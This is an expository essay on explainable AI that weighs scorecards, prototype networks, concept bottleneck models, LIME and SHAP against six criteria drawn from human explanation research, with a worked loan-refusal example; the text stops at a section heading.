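# Does any interpretable AI method explain the way people need?

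## What people expect of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It began about half a century ago with expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, and revived as machine learning spread into lending, medicine and criminal justice. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, divide its methods into two groups. A developer can choose a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, or train an opaque model, such as a large neural network, and then use a separate procedure to produce what researchers call post-hoc explanations.

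So far, no interpretable AI method by itself explains a decision in the way people need. Many come closer when a person supplies something the method lacks, such as the outcome the asker had expected. Two research groups say their own designs have all the main properties on their lists, and those designs are the strongest challenge to this conclusion.

The phrase "what people need" is vague enough to fit almost any answer, but research on how people explain things to each other provides a firmer basis for one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most work on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it helps a layperson.

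The survey had four findings. First, people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Second, they pick one or two causes from a sometimes endless number and treat those as the explanation. Third, they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and the most likely explanation is not always the one they find best. Fourth, explaining is a social exchange in which the *explainer* (the person or system that gives the explanation) adjusts to what the *explainee* (the person who receives it) already seems to believe.

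Nearly all the evidence behind these findings comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller applies it to machines using de Graaf and Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect the same kind of explanation from them. This is a reasonable assumption, but Ahn and Alikhani (2025) point out in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* that tests on AI users have given inconsistent results.

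The findings also cover only everyday explanation, which answers a question about one particular fact, such as why a bank turned down a loan or why a treatment failed for one patient. Scientific explanation deals with general relationships. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, the psychologist Hilton (1991) notes that ordinary people spontaneously ask about the unusual, whereas scientists tend to ask why things normally happen as they do and answer in terms of stable underlying characteristics.

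Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Human-friendly Explanations* also exempts some everyday cases from its advice to keep explanations short. People who are debugging a model, or who are legally required to specify every factor behind a decision, need a complete causal attribution, which lists all the causes. A method that overwhelms a loan applicant may therefore be what an engineer wants. Miller's findings set a standard for explanations to laypeople and to people with little time.

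### Fact and foil

A farmer in India may attribute a famine there to drought, while a World Health Organization official may attribute it to the government's failure to store enough food. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton argues that they are answering different questions about the same event. The farmer wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, while the official wants to know why there is one in India rather than in other countries. The famine in India this year is the *fact*, and the alternative the asker has in mind is the *foil*. A cause that explains the fact against one foil may not explain it against another.

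Miller applies the idea to AI with an imaginary system that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A person asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the system answers that the animal has eight legs, like a spider, whereas beetles have six. In Miller's simple table, spiders also have eight eyes and no wings, while beetles have two of each, but the answer can omit these differences because the leg count is enough to tell the two apart. If the person asks why a picture shows a fly instead of a beetle, the leg count doesn't help because both have six, but the number of eyes does, since flies have five and beetles have two.

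Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. This is similar to a controlled experiment. Suppose that of two patients, Smith and Jones, only Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, the syphilis explains why he developed paresis and Jones did not. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis but does not explain the difference between them.

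The cause must have no counterpart on the foil's side, and a rival account fails because it omits this condition. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a cause explains why P happened rather than Q if it would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. In his example, an invitation from Monash University explained why he went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. Similarly, a list of the inputs that pushed an AI model towards its output can be accurate and still fail to answer a contrastive question, because the foil may share some of those inputs.

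People seldom state the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask why something happened. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open the door for her. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the asker expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action equally well. Human listeners are good at working out the foil from language and tone, but a program usually can't use these cues. Reading the question as "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help, since Lipton showed that a full answer to that question has to give all the causes of P. Miller suggests asking the person, inferring the foil from gestures or gaze, or using the normal case as the foil. For example, a program that diagnoses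 glaucoma could contrast the patient with typical people who do not have it.

Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that a person who asks out of plain curiosity may want the whole causal story, and that people ask contrastive questions mostly when something unexpected has happened. The philosopher Gijsbers concludes that the two sides don't substantially disagree, once one understands how contrastive and non-contrastive explanations relate. Explaining AI decisions probably doesn't require settling the dispute, because people who question a refusal or a diagnosis usually expected a different outcome, which serves as the foil.

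Lipton admits that the Difference Condition leaves a harder problem unsolved. Fact and foil usually differ in several respects, some of which have opposing effects, and the condition alone does not determine which differences to mention.

### How people select causes

Choosing which causes to cite is hard even in a very short story. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky wrote one, a few paragraphs long, in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into the car of a Mr. Jones and kills him. Hilton's diagram of the story contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. As Miller recounts, Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine being one of Jones's relatives and to finish a sentence beginning "if only". Participants who had read that Jones took an unusual route home mostly wished he had taken a different route. Those who had read that he took his normal route but left early more often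 wished he had not left early. When the experimenters asked participants to sympathise with the teenager's family instead, participants wished the teenager had acted differently.

People choose which cause to cite partly by its *abnormality*. Hilton gives the case of a train that crashes while travelling fast, with a heavy load, over a bent rail. All three conditions were necessary for the crash, but the train normally runs at that speed and with that load, so people call the bent rail "the" cause and treat the rest as background. What counts as abnormal depends on the comparison. *Human-friendly Explanations* gives the example of a student who has not studied and fails a course because the teacher asked extra questions. If the teacher asks them 95 times out of 100, the natural explanation is that the student did not study, but if the teacher asks them only twice in 100 times, the better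 explanation is that the teacher asked them, even though the student is equally unprepared in both cases.

*Controllability* also matters. Miller reports another experiment, in which Girotto and colleagues described a man who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious; she later dies. He was delayed by a stop at a bar and by three things he had not intended, such as abnormal traffic. When imagining how events could have gone differently, participants overwhelmingly changed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was unusual for him.

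People also favour causes *close in time* to the outcome. Participants who played a teacher setting an exam chose easier questions when they believed the students had already studied than when they believed the students would study later, apparently because they expected more blame for hard questions if their choice was the latest event. This preference looks weaker than the other two. People will trace a death past the poison in a meal to the person who deliberately put it there. When two events in a chain are of the same type, Hilton and colleagues found little preference for the more recent one.

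Most of these experiments measured which events people mentally undo, but a designer of explanations needs to know which causes people cite. The two seem to be related. Hilton cites evidence from Wells and Gavanski that the conditions people are most likely to undo are also the ones they are most likely to judge as causes.

People seem to prefer explanations with few causes, even when the evidence favours more. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who has gained weight and suffers from fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred a single explanation, pregnancy, to a combination of no exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo suspected that they had merely judged the combination less probable, so she gave some participants the base rates of the diseases involved. This weakened the preference for one cause, but the combination still had to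 be much more probable before people chose it. *Human-friendly Explanations* concludes from such results that, as a rule of thumb, an AI should give one to three reasons, even if the world is more complicated.

Lombrozo's result is part of the basis for Miller's finding that a more probable explanation is not automatically a better one, and that a statistical regularity alone is a poor explanation. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam and is told that most students got about 50%. That answer is true but useless to her. A reason why most students did badly would be better, and a reason why she did would be better still. Probability can still help establish which causes are real, but it can't replace them in an explanation.

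### Explanation as conversation

Hilton treats finding and selecting causes as a separate stage from explaining them to someone. In *hypothesis generation*, the explainer works out what probably caused the event. In *explanation tuning*, the explainer fits that diagnosis to a particular person's question, and the rules of conversation apply.

Hilton takes those rules from the philosopher Paul Grice. Conversations are usually to some degree cooperative, in the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives of his view, and speakers are supposed to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Four maxims spell this out:

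- *Quality*: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- *Quantity*: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hilton applied these maxims to press reports on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Whether a true cause explains the explosion depends on the hearer. "Because it was launched in cold weather" is part of the true explanation, but it explains little to someone who doesn't know that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that cold makes rubber stiff. Someone who already knows about the cold learns nothing from that answer and should hear about the seals instead. A speaker who calls the seals "O-rings" to a hearer who doesn't know the term breaks the maxim of manner.

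Hilton's experiments found that people can judge an explanation to be less relevant without judging it to be less true. In one scenario, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they rated "because the hammer hit it" as less informative, less relevant and less good, but no less true. In another scenario, a factory worker blames his lung cancer on his workplace. When participants learned that he smokes heavily and has a family history of the disease, they doubted that his explanation was true. A designer who measures only accuracy will therefore miss explanations that are true but irrelevant.

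People adjust their explanations to what the listener already knows, without being told to. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report on George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Participants cited something abnormal about George to listeners who supposedly knew only the circumstances, and something abnormal about the circumstances to listeners who supposedly knew George. Irrelevant information can also weaken the effect of relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Irrelevant details about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases, as though people assumed that anything they were told must matter. The effect disappeared when the experimenters said they had chosen the details at random. Miller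 warns that if an AI system presents a full causal chain, the other causes could dilute the one useful cause in the same way.

In a conversation, the person can also ask follow-up questions. In Miller's spider example, the person asks how the system knew that there were eight legs, and the system highlights them on the picture. The person then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it refers to its training data. When the person asks why it did not consider an octopus, it replies that its function is only to classify arthropods. These questions concern the system's input, training and purpose, and no single explanation given in advance would have covered them all.

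Users of real systems ask at least as wide a range of questions. Liao and Varshney describe interviews in which 20 designers, working on 16 AI applications, listed the questions their users ask. The resulting list has more than 50 questions in nine categories, including why the system made a prediction, why it did not make a different one, how to change the case to get a different one, and what data the model was trained on. They argue that a good explanation depends on what its recipient knows and wants to achieve. A developer wants to fix the model, a regulator wants to audit it, and a person it has turned down may want to contest the decision or find a way around it.

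### Why faithfulness belongs on the list

*Human-friendly Explanations* calls it disturbing that people care less about whether an explanation is true than about its selectivity, its contrast and its social side. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to build trust.

Under Grice's maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false. A program that explains another program need not have any beliefs about it, so a requirement of truth has to apply to the explanation itself. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers often confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction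 that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

People can't be relied on to notice when an explanation misrepresents the model. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the model well enough to check the explanation, they would not need one. Better decisions don't show that an explanation is accurate either. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. An explanation may not even need content to satisfy people. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites work by Langer and colleagues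 on "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. People noticed when an explanation was missing, but an empty one could satisfy them.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) concludes that explainers have an incentive to pursue plausibility, that plausibility should not count as a property of the explanation, and that pursuing it in AI is an ethical issue. That is a good reason to use faithfulness as a criterion and leave plausibility out. But faithfulness is hard to establish. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no one will ever find a strictly faithful explanation method, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They ask that faithfulness be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. Six years later, researchers still had no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*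 (2026) describes a range of indirect tests that depend on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Six criteria and three verdicts

Miller's findings, with relevance separated from the other rules of conversation and faithfulness added, give six criteria.

| Criterion | What the explanation has to do |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Say what made the difference between the fact and the explainee's foil |
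| Selection | Give the one to three causes a person would pick out, not every cause |
| Causes | Cite causes, and not only probabilities or correlations |
| Relevance | Fit what this explainee asked, already knows and wants to do |
| Conversation | Follow the norms of cooperative talk on amount, relevance and clarity, and allow follow-up questions |
| Faithfulness | Be true of how the AI system reached its output |

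Each method gets one of three verdicts on each criterion. The criterion is *met* if the method supplies the property itself. It is *partly met* if the method can have the property once someone adds input, such as a foil typed in by the user or a designer's record of which features count as abnormal. It is *not met* if the method lacks the property. The verdicts apply to methods, not single outputs, so a method that happens to cite the right cause once does not meet the criterion of selection. The criteria sometimes conflict, so a method that does better on one may do worse on another.

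### A refused loan

A small example makes it possible to compare methods on the same decision. A lender scores each applicant on four features, which is the usual word for the inputs a model uses:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - \text{debt} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} + \text{years in job}$$

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of dollars, and the lender approves anyone who scores 8 or more. One applicant earns $40,000, owes $30,000, has missed one payment and has spent two years in the same job. The score is

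$$2 \times 4 - 3 - 3 \times 1 + 2 = 4,$$

and the lender refuses the loan.

Because the whole rule is visible, anyone can check with simple arithmetic whether an explanation is faithful to it. Each feature is also a cause of the decision, in the sense that changing it while holding the others fixed changes the score. This does not mean that the feature affects whether the applicant would repay, which depends on facts outside the lender's rule.

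The applicant most likely wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approved it, but might instead ask why they were refused when a colleague with a similar salary got a loan, or when the same lender approved them last year. The formula also lacks information that a human explainer would use, such as which of the four figures is unusual among applicants and which of them this applicant could change before applying again.

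## Scorecards, small decision trees, prototypes and concept models

The lender's formula is a *scorecard*, a model that gives each feature a fixed number of points and compares the total with a threshold. It needs no separate explainer because it is short enough to read. People wrote scorecards by hand long before machine learning. A 1928 criminological model predicted a higher risk of violating parole if a prisoner was a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Doctors have since developed hundreds of medical scorecards.

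Algorithms can now learn such models from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two examples that predict whether someone will be arrested again. One is a scorecard with five terms. For instance, two or more prior arrests add a point, and being 40 or older at release subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73.1%. The other is a *rule list*, which is a set of if-then rules that apply in order. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A *decision tree* arranges similar tests in branches, so the result of each test determines which comes next.

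The algorithm behind the rule list, CORELS, searches for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models like these instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. If the explanation matched the opaque model completely, nobody would need the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which ones.

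An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still be unfaithful, because it may rely on different features. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so an explanation that relies on race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately even though the model never uses race.

Complicated models also make user errors more likely. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

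Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data whose features already mean something to people. On data from Broward County, Florida, the short rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. She expects such results more generally because many different models often fit a limited set of data about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one.

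That makes a readable model likely, but does not guarantee that one exists for every task or that anyone can find it. Rudin accepts that the search can be computationally hard and require expert knowledge. Her evidence is also strongest for tables of meaningful features, rather than for data such as photographs, where a list of five pixels would explain nothing.

Her argument about faithfulness is convincing. But by "explanation" she means an understanding of how a model works, which is only the first of Hilton's two stages. A readable model shows all the causes of a decision, but someone still has to fit them to a particular person's question.

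### What the loan scorecard leaves open

The scorecard completely and faithfully explains why the refused applicant scored 4. Which of its four terms answers the applicant's question depends on the foil, the case the applicant is comparing this one with. Suppose the colleague who got a loan has the same income, debt and payment record, but has been in the job for six years. Suppose also that last year the applicant had the same income, owed only $10,000 and had missed no payments.

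| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant now | 8 | −3 | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| Colleague | 8 | −3 | −3 | 6 | 8 |
| Applicant last year | 8 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The applicant differs from the colleague only in time in the job, a term that raised the applicant's score. Someone looking for the terms that lowered the score would instead cite the debt or the missed payment, but the colleague has both. In the comparison with last year, the debt and the missed payment count against the applicant. Reversing only one of them would leave the score at 6 or 7, below the threshold of 8. The scorecard gives no reason to mention one rather than both, because it does not record which is unusual among applicants.

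Rule lists have the same gap. Rudin's list predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences. The reason is their age if we compare them with a 24-year-old with the same record, but their record if we compare them with a 22-year-old with one prior offence.

Rudin describes a type of model that comes closer to giving people the explanation they need. A lender might refuse anyone who has either a short credit history and a bad past trade, at least four bad past trades, or a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. Even if the model had hundreds of these clauses, the lender would need to show a refused applicant only one that applied to her. That clause would always distinguish her from the people the lender approved, since no clause applies to them. But if two clauses apply to her, the model does not determine which to show. She could fix the problem she was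 told about and be refused again because of the other.

All of this assumes that the model is small. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* concludes that people can grasp a whole model only if it is relatively simple, with few features and rules. With a larger one, they can at best understand a part, such as a single branch of a tree. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a set of studies of visual explanations, participants judged whether a simple two-level tree's prediction was correct, and they were right 86.5% of the time. *HIVE* also tested ProtoTree, a bird-recognition model with 511 decision points and up to ten steps per decision. Pilot participants found it overwhelming, so participants in the main study made only the last two decisions. They chose the right species out of four 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Size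 was probably not the only difficulty, because at each step they also had to judge whether part of one photo resembled part of another.

### Prototype networks

ProtoTree belongs to a family of image models that classify by resemblance. The original one is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed to imitate the way a birdwatcher might point to a head or a wing and compare it with a typical example. Rudin is one of its authors. It classifies a photo in four steps:

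1. The layers of an ordinary image network turn the photo into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by a list of numbers.
2. The model measures the distance between every patch and each stored *prototype*, which is a similar list of numbers for a typical part of one species. The version for 200 bird species has ten prototypes per species.
3. It converts each prototype's closest match into a similarity score.
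4. It adds up the weighted scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

If $d$ is the distance between a patch and a prototype, the similarity score is

$$\max_{\text{patches}} \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. A smaller distance gives a higher score. Training pulls patches towards the prototypes of their own species and pushes them away from the others. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species, so that the explanation can show a piece of a real picture.

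In one example, ProtoPNet correctly identifies a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head scores 6.499 for similarity to a typical head of that species, and its wing scores 4.392 for similarity to a typical wing. The model uses these scores to classify the bird, rather than generating them afterwards to explain its answer. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was built on, and it was more accurate than some of them.

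Prototype explanations only work if people see the same resemblances as the model. Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people for each study through an online task marketplace, and asked some of them to rate how similar the matched parts looked. The ratings had no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's scores, and almost none (0.06) with ProtoTree's. ProtoPNet's explanations also made many wrong answers look right, as participants accepted 53.6% of its incorrect predictions, compared with 73.2% of its correct ones.

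Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, considered such ratings unreliable because people interpret the points on a scale differently. They instead showed participants two matches at a time and asked which had similar regions, allowing "both" and "none" as answers. The results were hardly better, with participants accepting about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches and 43% of those from the best of the six prototype methods tested.

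In another of their experiments, people correctly guessed ProtoPNet's prediction 96% of the time. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because participants saw the ten best-matching prototypes, each with a confidence level and species number, and could find the answer by comparing the numbers without seeing any resemblance. The researchers also excluded photos for which those ten prototypes alone would not have produced the model's decision.

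The pictures can also mislead because ProtoPNet highlights only the part of the photo that matches a prototype, while the match depends on the entire image, as Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*. The background may therefore contribute to the score of a highlighted head. They redesigned the network to tie each match to a real part. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that the prototypes tend to repeat each other, so ten prototypes may give far fewer than ten distinct reasons. Prototypes are also unlabelled, so a matching wing could be a match in colour, shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second method to explain the prototypes.

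### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts that people have chosen, then predict the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. One network predicts ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. A second, smaller network turns those ten values into a grade of severity. The full model's average error was slightly lower than that of an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3). A similar model, which identifies birds using 112 attributes such as wing colour, misclassified 19.9% of photos, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

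A radiologist can correct the model's concepts. If she sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the model's value for bone spurs and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections without having radiologists use the system. They replaced two predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded, which reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

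As with the loan formula, these corrections show causes within the model, not in the world. Koh and colleagues note that if swelling accompanied arthritis without causing it, changing the model's value for swelling could still change the grade it gives.

The main threat to faithfulness is *concept leakage*. A model might give "black wing" a value of 0.83 for one bird and 0.79 for another, and the difference could carry information about the species that has nothing to do with wings. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that the second stage relies on this leaked information instead of the concept, which undermines both the explanation and any correction a user makes. Koh and colleagues had earlier found that correcting an x-ray model's concepts to their true values made its grades slightly worse when training had given little weight to getting the concepts right.

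A more basic problem is that the bird model may recognise the species first and then fill in its usual attributes, the reverse of what the explanation implies. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes in training, so a network could do well this way. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that a simple model had much more trouble learning the bird attributes than the species. On a measure where 100% is perfect, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, which fits this suspicion.

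Developers can reduce leakage by training the two stages separately or by limiting each concept to yes or no. Labelling concepts by hand is also expensive, so newer concept models use a language model to propose concepts and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to determine which ones fit each picture. Developers can then add a concept layer to a large network that is already trained. But *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) reports that these versions are still less accurate than standard image models and that CLIP's labels can be unreliable. If a label is wrong, the explanation may name a concept that is not in the picture.

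Even accurate concepts are of little use if there are too many. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people either explanations made of weighted concepts or, for comparison, sets of example images. Those who saw concepts marked which ones were present in a photo. Everyone then guessed which of four classes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's prediction guessed correctly |
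|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

People took longer with more concepts, but their guesses did not improve and were barely better than with examples. The study tested this form of explanation and not a concept bottleneck model itself, but the bird model uses 112 attributes, far more than the study covered.

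When the researchers asked how many concepts people would prefer, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, 12% chose the smallest option, 4, and 6% chose 64. This seems to conflict with the rule of thumb that people want one to three reasons, but participants had also seen that explanations with fewer concepts matched the model less often, and some said they chose a longer one for that reason. People may want a short explanation only if it is still accurate.

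### How these models do on the six criteria

| Criterion | Scorecards, rule lists and small trees | Prototype networks | Concept bottleneck models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Selection | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Causes | Met | Met | Met |
| Relevance | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Conversation | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
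| Faithfulness | Met | Partly met | Partly met |

All three kinds of model contain the numbers needed for a *contrast*, but someone has to choose the alternative answer to compare with. For one photo of a clay-colored sparrow, ProtoPNet gave the bird's head a score of 3.954 for that species and 1.447 for Brewer's sparrow, which begins to explain why it chose the first over the second.

*Selection* requires a record of which features are unusual or within a person's control. A designer can attach that record to named features and concepts, but not to unnamed pieces of photographs. Named concepts also help with *relevance*, because a designer can choose ones that the intended users already know. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that concept bottleneck models rest on the assumption that the chosen concepts are explanatory,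 so a list of concepts chosen by a radiologist may mean little to the patient.

All three meet the criterion of *causes* because the values in their explanations produce the output. For *conversation*, anyone can change a value in a scorecard or a concept model and see how the output changes, which answers one kind of follow-up question. A person still has to decide what to say and how much.

Only scorecards and small decision trees fully meet the criterion of *faithfulness*. Prototype and concept models also calculate their predictions from the scores they show, but a score may not measure the highlighted wing or the concept "black wing" it is shown with, so someone has to check.

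## Feature importance scores from LIME and SHAP

Nobody can read a neural network with millions of weights the way they read a scorecard. The two best-known methods for explaining such models, LIME and SHAP, give each feature a number for how far it pushed a particular output up or down. Both are post-hoc methods. In their general form, they feed the model altered versions of the input and record how the output changes, without looking inside the model.

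### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A small enough piece of a curve looks almost straight, and LIME relies on the same idea: near one input, a simple weighted sum can imitate a complicated model. It finds that sum in five steps:

1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photo.
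2. It makes many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
3. It gets the model's output for every copy.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It picks a limited number of parts, K, and finds the weighted sum of them that best matches the outputs.

In symbols, the explanation of an input $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

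Here $f$ is the model, $z$ is an altered copy of the original $x$, $z'$ lists which parts of $z$ are on, and $g$ is a candidate sum. $D(x,z)$ is the distance between $x$ and $z$, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ rules out any sum with more than K parts.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online messages into Christianity and atheism. The program correctly sorted 94% of messages that were not in its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who sees this knows that the program will probably fail elsewhere, which they could not have learned from the accuracy figure alone.

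### How SHAP works

LIME weights its copies by a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that this can produce inconsistent scores, and proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as an alternative. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. The features are the players and the model's output is what they divide:

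$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The score of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$. $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset without $i$, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. The *value function* $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change in that output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP score is therefore the change in the model's average output from revealing a feature, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

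The order in which SHAP adds features matters when they interact. For example, a lender might refuse only people who have both a large debt and a missed payment. For a customer with neither, adding the debt first changes nothing, and then adding the missed payment causes a refusal. In the reverse order, adding the debt causes the refusal. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each feature half the credit.

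SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that also meet two other conditions: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature counts for more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this proof takes as given the value function, which defines the output when only some features are known. A model usually can't run with a feature such as income left blank, so someone has to decide what to fill in.

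### One refusal with two leading causes

The simplest choice is to fill each gap with a *reference* customer's figure. For a weighted sum like the lender's formula, each SHAP score is then the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the reference figure. LIME produces the same scores if it keeps all four features and switches a feature off by replacing the applicant's figure with the reference figure.

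The table compares the refused applicant with two reference customers, A and B.

| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's figures | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Customer A's figures | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Contributions against A | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −8 |
| Customer B's figures | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Contributions against B | 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −5 |

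When the applicant is compared with customer A, the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal. Customer B has also missed a payment, so in that comparison the missed payment contributes nothing and the main reason is the applicant's short time in the job. The applicant, the formula and the arithmetic are the same in both cases. The scores explain why the applicant got 4 rather than 12 or 9, so the reference customer is a foil, though it is seldom listed with the scores.

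With a single reference case, SHAP respects Lipton's Difference Condition, since any feature on which the applicant and the reference case agree gets a score of zero. If the reference is the colleague who got a loan, the only nonzero score is −4, for years in the job. This is what an applicant who asks about the colleague needs to know. SHAP can answer a contrastive question well, but only if someone supplies the right foil.

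### Who chooses the reference

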